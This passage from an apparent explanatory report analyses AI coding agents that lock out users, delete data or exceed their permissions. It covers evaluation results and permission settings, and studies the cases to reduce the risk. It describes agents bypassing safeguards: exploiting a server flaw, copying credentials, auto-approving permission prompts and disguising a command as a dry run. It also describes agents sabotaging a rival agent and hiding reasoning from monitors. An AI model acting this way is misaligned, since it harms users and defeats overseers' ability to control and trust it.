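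The agent's reply to Yue doesn't show whether her instruction was still in its prompt during the deletions. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it, which, taken literally, contradicts her explanation. But her question reminded the agent of the rule, so it could have given the same answer either way.

Losing the instruction during compaction is the easiest cause to confirm or exclude if the harness saves the exact text it sends. An investigator can check the last prompt before the harmful command. The agent could not have followed the instruction if it is missing from that prompt, but if it is there, compaction didn't remove it. A harness can reduce the risk by adding the user's constraints to every prompt instead of relying on the summary to preserve them, although the agent may still break a rule it has just read.

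### The agent works around an obstacle

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, writes that the company described four types of behavior, including exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing limits on access to public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

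In one test, Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, so it found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there and complete its calculations. In other cases, models reached public data without paying the fee, or used link-shortening services to get around a length limit on Anthropic's web tools. Anthropic had set that limit to block unwanted actions.

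All of these actions served the task. OpenAI describes the same pattern in a case where a remote job could not read its files in the cloud. GPT-5.6 searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but had not authorized it to move credentials. OpenAI suspects this behavior comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasizes persistence. Telling an agent to "keep going until it works" may therefore make it less likely to obey "do not drop my connection" in the same prompt.

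Training may help explain why an agent breaks a constraint. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completed tasks, so if a workaround completes the task and the automatic grader accepts it, training makes the workaround more likely. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. This makes the explanation credible but doesn't establish that those environments caused any particular incident.

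In monitoring of Mythos Preview and its earlier versions, attempts to bypass restrictions were most common when the model lacked access its task required, or when an outage or bug stopped it from continuing. Anthropic describes an earlier version that tried to start a second agent with permission checks turned off. When that was blocked, the model started the agent with the normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever a permission prompt appeared.

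The order of events therefore helps to identify this cause. A command fails or the harness refuses it, and the agent then achieves the same goal another way. For example, an agent that looked for a stored password after a failed login would be working around the failure. Repeating the failed command, as agents do after a failed login at MIT CSAIL, has a different cause, because the agent wrongly predicts what trying again will do.

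A lockout can have more than one cause. In the firewall example, the agent had the wrong port, and it also used `--force` to bypass the warning, which was the last chance for somebody to notice the error.

### An experiment with permitted but unassigned actions

Real incidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which circumstance mattered. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, kept the agents' rights and tasks fixed and varied how the prompt described their situation. The experiment uses a common arrangement in which an account has rights over many resources but each agent is responsible for only one.

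In the main simulation, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release. A written record assigns each agent one pipeline, a series of automated jobs that has to finish by the twelfth round. The pipelines compete for a limited pool of machines, and each agent has the system access to cancel or restart the other's jobs. Kanchi counts a violation when an agent changes the state of the other's pipeline. A fixed program counts violations from the logs, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

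Kanchi varied three things. The prompt's list of possible actions either included the action against the other pipeline or left it out, although the tool for it was always available. The prompt either stated the consequence of that action or did not. The reward depended either on the agent's own result or on its result compared with the other agent's, according to the formula

R = (1 − λ)S + λ(50 + (S − T)/2)

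Here S is the agent's own score, T is the other agent's score, and λ sets how competitive the reward is. With λ = 0, only the agent's own score counts. With λ = 1, an agent that scores 0 while the other scores 100 receives 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it also brings the other agent's score down to 0, it receives 50, so sabotage raises its reward even though nobody asked for it.

Each combination ran 52 times for each of three models. The table gives the number of runs with a violation.

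| What the agent was shown | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed, in any of four combinations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, own-result reward, consequence not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, own-result reward, consequence stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competitive reward, consequence not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competitive reward, consequence stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

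The right to interfere was the same in every row, so it cannot explain the differences. Listing the action affected the results, and stating its consequence under a competitive reward raised the count for all three models. Some of GLM-5's zeros are weak evidence because it returned empty text for about a third of its calls in two of the combinations without a listed action.

A smaller trial used a simulated queue of security incidents, with ten runs per condition. Kanchi writes that no model in this trial broke the constraint when the action was not listed, but the paper's table records one violation by GLM-5 in that condition. Listing an action makes a violation much more likely, though a violation can occur without it.

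These agents did not cause the harm by accident. In 88 percent of the violations in the release simulation, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent. In the incident queue, 43 of 44 violations came from an agent that was blocked from a shared resource at that moment, which resembles the workarounds in Anthropic's report. But the competitive reward is a strong incentive, and ordinary administration doesn't reward an agent when a neighboring server fails, so the counts are a poor guide to how often agents would do this in daily use.

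Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 runs. Individual conditions had only 10 or 20 runs per model, and Kanchi calculates that a model with no violations in ten runs could still have a true violation rate of up to about 26 percent. Opus 5.5 may also have recognized that it was in a test. The models cited harm or fairness in about 88 percent of their refusals and the assignment in only about 28 percent. A model that holds back because it sees harm offers little protection when a command looks harmless, as `ufw enable` does.

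Kanchi also tested a rule that refuses any action on a resource assigned to another agent. In a revised version of the incident queue, violations fell from 27 of 40 runs to none for Sonnet 4.5, and from 24 to none for DeepSeek. The rule could not stop an agent from overstating the severity of its own incident to get ahead of the other agent, because that action stayed within its assignment. Nor would it stop an agent from locking out its user while changing a server's firewall, because changing that firewall is its assigned task.

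### Mistake or misalignment

Developers disagree, sometimes within one company, about whether to call such failures mistakes or misalignment. A mistake comes from a false belief or a slip. Misalignment means a model's tendencies differ from what its developers and users want, and it doesn't require a secret plan or hostility to the user.

GPT-5.6 deleted home directories after mishandling one variable, which OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" (quoted in Willison 2026). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company also said this should not happen even in full-access mode. OpenAI used a stronger term in the model's system card, published a week before Sottiaux's statement. The card classes deleting cloud data without the user's approval as misaligned behavior of severity 3, one step below the top of the scale, because a reasonable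 user would not expect it and would strongly object.

The owner of a deleted home directory would object just as strongly. The two descriptions are still compatible, because OpenAI uses a monitor that examines the model's written reasoning to decide whether its behavior is misaligned. A wrong variable in an otherwise careful plan might never count as misaligned, however much damage it causes. Severity 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, so a model can reach severity 3 while trying to do what the user asked. OpenAI has not observed GPT-5.6 acting on such a plan.

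In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic uses "reckless" for much the same behavior: cases in which the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated safety constraints. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it uses the term loosely and generally doesn't mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. In one example, a researcher asked an earlier version to end a single evaluation running on a server. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. In this sense, an agent that drops a connection after a clear warning could be reckless whether it misunderstood the firewall or didn't care.

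By September 2026, "recklessness" had acquired a stronger meaning. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic defined it as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and counted it as an alignment issue. This definition describes the model's disposition, which the earlier footnote did not. Anthropic also identified "biased reasoning," in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Such reasoning blurs the distinction between mistake and misalignment, because each false belief is a mistake, but if the errors regularly favor continuing with the task, they point to a tendency that better information alone may not correct.

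Anthropic's strongest evidence that models sometimes break constraints knowingly comes from their internal activity. Its researchers examined this activity in Mythos Preview, including earlier versions, during unwanted actions. They regularly found patterns associated with rule violation, security risk and concealment, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Anthropic found similar signs in some cases with Mythos 5 and concluded that the model was aware it was doing something it shouldn't.

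This evidence suggests that those cases were not innocent slips. But a pattern associated with rule violation might become active just because the model is processing a rule, so it doesn't show how the rule affected the model's choice. The researchers also selected episodes of bad behavior, so their findings don't show what happens inside a model that merely forgets a port number. Anthropic is fairly confident that in Mythos Preview's severe incidents, the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

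The label affects what people expect from better models. An agent that knows more about firewalls should make fewer wrong predictions about them, but it may still tend to push through obstacles, and it will have more ways to do so. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous routes.

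### Evidence that would decide a case

The most useful evidence about a particular lockout dates from before the connection dropped. The full prompt shows whether the instruction to keep the connection was still there. Earlier outputs show what the agent could have known about the server, and its reasoning may show what it expected the command to do. OpenAI found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning detected problems substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. But reasoning alone isn't enough, because in some tests GPT-5.6 presented unverified work as complete in its final answer but not in its reasoning.

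An investigator can also rerun the session on a copy of the server, changing one thing each time. The table applies this to an agent that enabled a firewall and locked out its user.

| Suspected cause | Change before the rerun | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect not foreseen | State that SSH uses port 2222 | The agent opens that port first |
| Permission read broadly | Forbid enabling the firewall | The agent stops or asks |
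| Work past the end of the task | Specify the last step | The agent stops there |
| Instruction lost in a summary | Restore it to the latest prompt | The agent protects the connection |
| Obstacle worked around | Remove the obstacle | The agent stays on the permitted route |

These tests overlap because forbidding the command would also stop an agent that had failed to foresee its effect. It therefore makes sense to supply the missing fact first. A single rerun is weak evidence, since the same prompt can lead to different commands. When a copy of the original system isn't available, a second model can imitate its tools' output. OpenAI uses this method to replay internal coding sessions. When it asked a model to tell the real session from the imitation, the model picked the imitation 42 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

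Concealment is strong evidence against an honest mistake, particularly when it comes before anyone has complained. The Mythos Preview card describes a case in which an earlier version was told to take only read-only actions but needed information it could get only by posting a comment. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment and added a line of output describing the command as a dry run. After the harness denied the command, the model claimed the attempt had been an accident. That is very hard to believe, because the command already included the false label.

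The model's later explanation is much weaker evidence. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs recounts how the founder of PocketOS asked the agent why it had deleted the company's database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, had not checked, and had broken its own rules. The model wrote this after the damage, in answer to a question that invited a confession. It has no reliable record of what produced its earlier command and can generate a plausible reason as easily as a true one. An investigator can use a log to confirm that the agent never opened the documentation, but not that it guessed.

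The wording of the question also affects the answer. In tests on its internal systems, Anthropic found that Claude models sometimes hid that they had seen data they were not supposed to use. The models were less likely to admit using it when the researchers called this cheating. An owner who angrily asks an agent why it ignored an order may get a different account from one who asks which commands it ran.

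Even the better evidence, the session record, may be hard to reach after a lockout, because coding agents commonly save it on the machine where they run. If that machine is the server, the user has to get back in before anyone can find out why the connection dropped.

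## How often agents cause damage they were not asked for

To measure the damage an agent causes, a researcher needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent works on a server for an hour, and by the end the disk is full, a security certificate has expired and nobody can log in over SSH. If a log was already filling the disk and the certificate was due to expire that day, only the lockout counts against the agent, because an identical server with no agent would have had the other two problems anyway. Comparing the server with its state an hour earlier would wrongly attribute all three problems to the agent.

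Researchers can't observe what would have happened on a live system in the same hour without the agent, so they have to estimate it or work with copies and simulations.

### Attainable utility preservation

In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, a formula that includes such a baseline. It rewards an agent for doing its task but subtracts a penalty if an action changes how well the agent could achieve other goals. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

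R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and R is the reward for the task. Each Qᵢ estimates how well the agent could achieve some other goal, i, from then on. The penalty is the sum of the changes in these estimates compared with doing nothing, divided by their total under doing nothing. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

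In the earlier firewall example, an agent administers a server through port 2222. The other goals here are installing an update tomorrow and copying a backup off the server. If the agent does nothing, it can achieve both, so each has a value of 1. After a lockout, each falls to 0.2, because somebody might still restore access through the provider's console. The table uses these invented values, with λ = 1.5 and a task reward of 1 for an active firewall.

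| Action | Task reward | Value of each other goal | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open port 2222, then enable the firewall | 1 | 0.95 | 1.5 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Enable the firewall with only port 22 open | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 × 1.6 / 2 = 1.2 | −0.2 |

The agent would open port 2222 before turning on the firewall. If it didn't know about that option, it would leave the firewall off, because a lockout scores less than doing nothing. It would keep the connection without being told to, because many other goals depend on one. But this result depends on λ. With λ = 1, the lockout would score 0.2, which is more than doing nothing.

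The formula also relies on the agent's predictions. An agent that wrongly believes SSH uses port 22 expects that it can still install the update and copy the backup afterward, so it calculates almost no penalty for the command that locks it out. And the formula measures only the agent's abilities, not the user's. An agent running on the server itself could still install the update and send the backup elsewhere after a lockout, so its penalty would be close to zero even though the user could not log in.

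Turner and his colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds and, in a 2020 follow-up, in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. The agents in both tests were small programs trained for those games. A language-model agent can write almost any command, and its harness doesn't calculate the values the formula needs. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on a language-model agent that administers real machines. Developers now count narrower kinds of harm.

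### Overwriting the user's work

OpenAI's destructive-action test measures whether an agent preserves edits that a user makes while it is working. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits. For example, an agent asked to "reset the branch" may run a command that discards them. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

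| Model | Avoids destruction | Avoids destruction and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not given |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The blogger thezvi notes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that GPT-5.3-Codex still failed to avoid destruction in 12 percent of cases.

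GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, scores 0.83 for avoiding data destruction but 0.44 on a combined score that also requires it to complete a challenging task. OpenAI added the combined score because an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 1 for avoidance. If the scores are shares of runs, then in 100 runs Sol overwrites the user's work in 17, preserves it but gets the task wrong in 39, and does both right in 44. GPT-5.5 also gets 44 runs entirely right, so users who care only about finished work would see no difference between the two models, but it overwrites the user's work in only 12.

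The scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a prompt in the Codex command-line tool that makes the model ask the user about conflicting edits before it continues. OpenAI tested earlier models with such cautionary prompts, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. Adding and later removing the prompt may therefore explain some of the rise to 0.88 and some of the fall that followed.

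The test inserts the conflicting edits on purpose, so it can't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. This risk is much lower for a user who doesn't edit the files while the agent is working.

Anthropic's models have improved on a test of destructive actions on live systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the two companies' results are not comparable. Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, also sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

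### Office work with traps

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more kinds of damage. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks contained traps, including ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions, but all of them could be completed safely. The table shows how often two models produced each unwanted outcome when they had no policy telling them when to ask for confirmation.

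| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.0% |

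Of these outcomes, service disruption is the most similar to a lockout. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, each disrupted a service in 0.6 percent of cases. But OpenAI doesn't define service disruption, and damage to a sales application doesn't show what an agent would do to a firewall.

Astra's result of zero disruptions also doesn't prove that its true rate is zero. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 300, a model with a true disruption rate of about 1 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of causing none. When OpenAI gave Astra a confirmation policy, it recorded disruptions in 0.3 percent of cases. Telling a model to ask for confirmation more often is unlikely to cause disruptions, so both results probably reflect a rate that is low but above zero.

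### Warnings and explicit limits

An agent that meets an obstacle is more likely to do something its user didn't want, as the workarounds in Anthropic's October report showed. Every run of OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test begins just after the agent has met a barrier in a work environment, such as an "access denied" error or a notice that a policy forbids some content. The agent fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier prevented. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

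These are rates per barrier, not per task. If an agent met a barrier in one task out of 50 and behaved like Sol, it would work around a barrier in about 1.3 percent of its tasks. OpenAI says that most of the situations were low-stakes and that it ran the test without safeguards that would plausibly stop many of the workarounds. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra's training finished, so Astra cannot have learned the right answers from it.

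In a later version of the test, OpenAI gave Astra simulated time limits from four minutes to one year, and the failure rate stayed between 15.0 and 17.2 percent. OpenAI also tested Astra inside dots, its always-on agents, which keep working in the same environment from one assignment to the next. Each run began with one task and ended with another, and the limits on what the agent could do often changed in between without anyone telling it. The agent exceeded its assignment with limited consequences in 8.6 percent of runs when there were five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 percent when there were ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but an agent that maintains a server for weeks works under similar conditions.

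The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises. Earlier attempts at the exercises had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets such as open-source software projects. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs. No real project was at risk, because other models simulated everything Astra did.

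The explicit rule cut violations from 12 percent to 0.4 percent, which is a strong reason to write limits down. An instruction like "Do not drop my connection" probably works less well because it specifies a result to avoid, while the institute's rule specified an action that Astra could recognize in advance.

### Replaying real work

Tests designed to provoke failures produce more of them than ordinary work does. OpenAI estimates ordinary failure rates with a method it calls deployment simulation, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes a recorded conversation, removes the old model's last response, has a new model write a replacement, and checks the replacement for unwanted behavior.

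In coding sessions, another model imitates the output of the agent's tools. At first, a judge mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool outputs.

To evaluate Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, once with Sol and once with Astra. An automated monitor rated the severity of each response from 0 to 4. Most misaligned behavior falls at the low end, such as a model overstating its success. Severity 3, the level at which a reasonable user would strongly object, includes turning off a monitoring system and deleting things without approval. Severity 4 covers broader misaligned plans.

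Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, equal to 0.135 percent of tasks, and Astra received 34, or 0.063 percent. Neither received a flag at severity 4. Flags at severity 1 or 2 were far more common, at 19.46 percent of tasks for Sol and 13.62 percent for Astra. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 73 to 34 on the same tasks, so Astra's improvement over Sol is probably real. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials.

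A newer model is not always safer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, a replay showed that it reached severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI ran another replay, on 50,319 tasks, for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released after Astra. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The severity scale measures how objectionable the agent's conduct is, not how much damage it does. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from a version of the code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. This counts as severity 3 whether or not the changes caused an outage. An agent that carefully opens the wrong port and locks everybody out might not be flagged, because the monitor relies on the agent's written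 reasoning.

OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In tests on ChatGPT conversations, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or as 6.7, and the worst errors were about ten times larger. The method also replays only one response per conversation, so if an agent's change causes damage that only becomes apparent three requests later, the replay misses it.

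The comparison is between two models, so it doesn't estimate what would have happened if OpenAI's employees had done the same 54,218 tasks by hand. Older warnings in `ufw` and pfSense show that people lock themselves out of servers too, but none of these tests includes a human administrator.

### Models that notice they are being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which weakens every test result above. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified ordinary test material, including widely used coding benchmarks, as a test almost 100 percent of the time. It gave the same label to only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1 percent of replayed traffic, which is a good reason to test models by replaying real conversations.

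The advantage is smaller for newer models and for coding work. In the replay of 54,218 tasks, a possible test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 percent of cases and in Sol's in 2.8 percent. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags at severity 3 than Sol. So Astra's stated awareness of a possible test doesn't explain its better result.

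Astra may also have noticed without writing it down. It has more control over what appears in its reasoning than earlier models. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent, for reasoning of similar length. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to write down incriminating information. Because the monitor in the replay relies on written reasoning, some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could come from what Astra leaves out. Such omissions matter less for openly destructive commands, which OpenAI thinks a monitor could usually recognize from the actions alone.

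Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran its own tests on Astra and found that 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning effort mentioned being evaluated. It concluded that the low rates of bad behavior it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look better or worse. It may be careful because it expects a grader, or careless because it thinks nothing around it is real. Claude was careless in this way in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, when it attacked real companies while discounting signs that they were real. A test of server administration could go wrong in the same way, because an agent that suspects the server is a disposable copy has little reason to protect the connection.

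### What users report

User complaints provide evidence from real work. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public problem reports filed by users, from the pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures, which left 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 incidents, many of them involving Claude Code.

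The reviewers sorted the incidents into 33 types of risk, and a single incident could belong to several. These were the most common.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed code, data or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the session or its rules | 89 | 16.3% |
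| Falsely reported its own actions | 86 | 15.7% |

Lockouts have no category of their own. A lockout that broke an instruction would belong in the first row. Others might count as "environment corruption," which covers changes that leave a machine or its deployment process unusable. The researchers found 24 cases of environment corruption.

They also rated each incident from 1, for trivial matters of style, to 5, for immediate and irreversible harm. They rated 176 incidents 4 (high) and 150 incidents 5 (critical), together about 60 percent of the total. 411 incidents degraded a system and 170 caused data loss. Failures were especially severe in setup and configuration, the kind of work in which an agent would change a firewall, where 68.4 percent were rated high or critical.

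The problem reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many tasks these users gave their agents. They don't show that agents damage something in 40 percent of tasks, or that 60 percent of their mistakes are severe. Suppose one agent completes a million tasks and draws 100 complaints, while another completes 10,000 and draws 10. The first agent has ten times the complaints but a tenth of the complaint rate, 0.01 percent against 0.1 percent. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives the share of problem reports that concern safety, not the rate of damage per task.

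People also choose what to report. A developer will probably report losing three weeks of work but not finding a stray temporary file, which raises the share of severe incidents in the reports. But companies often handle their worst failures privately, so public reports omit some serious cases. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure per task, yet they also conclude that giving an agent more power to change things makes a breakdown significantly more likely. That is plausible, but their counts can't establish it, because people may just use agents more often to fix bugs and configure software.

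The incidents are good evidence of what can go wrong, but the reports extend only to about January 2026, before the release of GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. At least one type of failure was already becoming rarer, with reports of agents losing track of a session falling from a peak of 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. The researchers suggest this may be because newer models can read more text at once, but many reports don't name the model version.

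### The missing lockout test

None of these tests measures how often an agent cuts its own connection, and apparently no other published test does. OpenAI's destructive-action test covers files, its workplace tests use office applications, and its replay tracks the kinds of conduct a user would object to. Anthropic's published failure rates cover destructive actions in general.

Replaying old sessions would measure lockouts poorly, even with a category for them. When the agent in the replay enables a firewall, no real server blocks its packets. Another model has to predict that the connection would drop, and then stop returning output. If SSH runs on a different port but both models treat it as port 22, the second model will report success and the session will continue, so the replay will miss a lockout caused by the agent's wrong prediction.

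A direct test would be cheap. A researcher could rent a virtual machine, move SSH to an unusual port, ask an agent to tighten the firewall without dropping the connection, and then try a new login from outside. Repeating this with faulty routes, login settings and file permissions would also cover delayed lockouts. An identical machine that performs no task would serve as the baseline.

### Small rates over many tasks

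A severity-3 flag is unlikely in any one task but likely over thousands. If tasks are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate per task. At Astra's rate of 0.063 percent (34 flags in 54,218 tasks), a developer who gives an agent 1,000 tasks has a 47 percent chance of at least one flag, and after 5,000 tasks the chance is about 96 percent. A company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day should expect about 230 flags a year with Astra and about 490 with Sol. These figures illustrate the effect of scale and are not forecasts for any particular company, because OpenAI's employees may use agents quite differently from other people.

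A much rarer failure can still matter. If agents locked out their users in one task per 100,000, the same company would have three or four lockouts a year. A replay of 54,218 tasks would contain about half a lockout on average, and 58 percent of the time it would contain none, even if the simulation were perfect. If a replay of that size showed no lockouts, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, or one lockout every two or three weeks at this company.

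The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per response or per task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with their permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent produces at least one for each round of commands. If a task takes 100 completions and the failures are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01 percent per completion means that almost 1 percent of tasks include a failure.

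Failures are rarely spread evenly. A company that sets up 200 servers in the same way may ask agents to make the same firewall change on all of them. If SSH uses an unexpected port on one server, it probably does on the rest, so the agents may lock the company out of every server on the same evening. The long-run average failure rate stays the same, but the company must recover all 200 at once.

Increased use can also offset better behavior. Astra received roughly half as many severity-3 flags as Sol on the same tasks, so a company that switches from Sol to Astra and doubles the workload will get about as many flags as before.

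## Permission prompts: asking a person before a command runs

A permission prompt requires a person to approve a command before the harness runs it. The connection still works at that point, so rejecting the command can prevent a lockout. But the prompt only helps if the person can tell which command is dangerous.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the agent in the earlier firewall example is Claude Code, running on the user's laptop in Manual mode, where the harness asks the user before running most commands. The agent has opened port 22, but SSH on this server uses port 2222, and the agent is about to turn on the firewall.

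1. The model writes `ssh server sudo ufw --force enable` as a request to use the shell tool. Nothing has changed on the server yet.
2. The harness compares the command's text with the user's rules. It checks deny rules first, then rules that always ask, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad ban.
3. If no rule matches, the harness pauses the loop and shows the person the command with a one-line description. The person can approve it once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in the person's place.
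4. After a yes, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's prompt. After a plain no, the agent stops and waits for the user.

The person can attach a comment when approving or refusing a command. The model receives a comment on a refusal as the reason for it, and the agent continues with that in mind. But the model receives a comment on an approval only after the command has run. If a command would cause a lockout and the person answers "yes, but check the SSH port first", the command runs anyway and the agent gets the advice too late to act on it.

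When a user approves all similar commands, Claude Code saves the rule for later sessions in the same project. The rule matches the start of a command and lets the rest vary. A rule that allowed everything beginning with `ssh server` would cover both listing files and changing the firewall.

Unlike an instruction in the prompt, these rules hold whatever the model does, because the harness enforces them.

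### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

How often the harness asks depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes six of them for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and exploring, while edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Manual | Reading files in the project, and a built-in list of read-only commands |
| acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, inside the working folder |
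| auto | Most actions, after a second model has reviewed the riskier ones |
| dontAsk | What Manual mode would run unasked and what the user's rules allow, with everything else refused |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything |

Recent versions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise, so a new user now sees few prompts. Even bypassPermissions mode normally checks `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at places such as the home directory. That check covers only deletions, so it doesn't stop `ufw enable`.

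On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also will not start as root in bypassPermissions mode, except inside a recognized sandbox. This blocks the most dangerous way to run an agent on a server. It does not stop an agent on a laptop from logging in to the server as root, because the harness itself runs under an ordinary account.

OpenAI's Codex has two permission settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can reach. In `read-only`, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files in the project and run routine local commands. `danger-full-access` removes the limits. The approval policy determines when Codex asks for permission. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set; under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox; and under `never`, it doesn't ask. Full-access mode,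 in which GPT-5.6 deleted home directories, combines `danger-full-access` with `never`.

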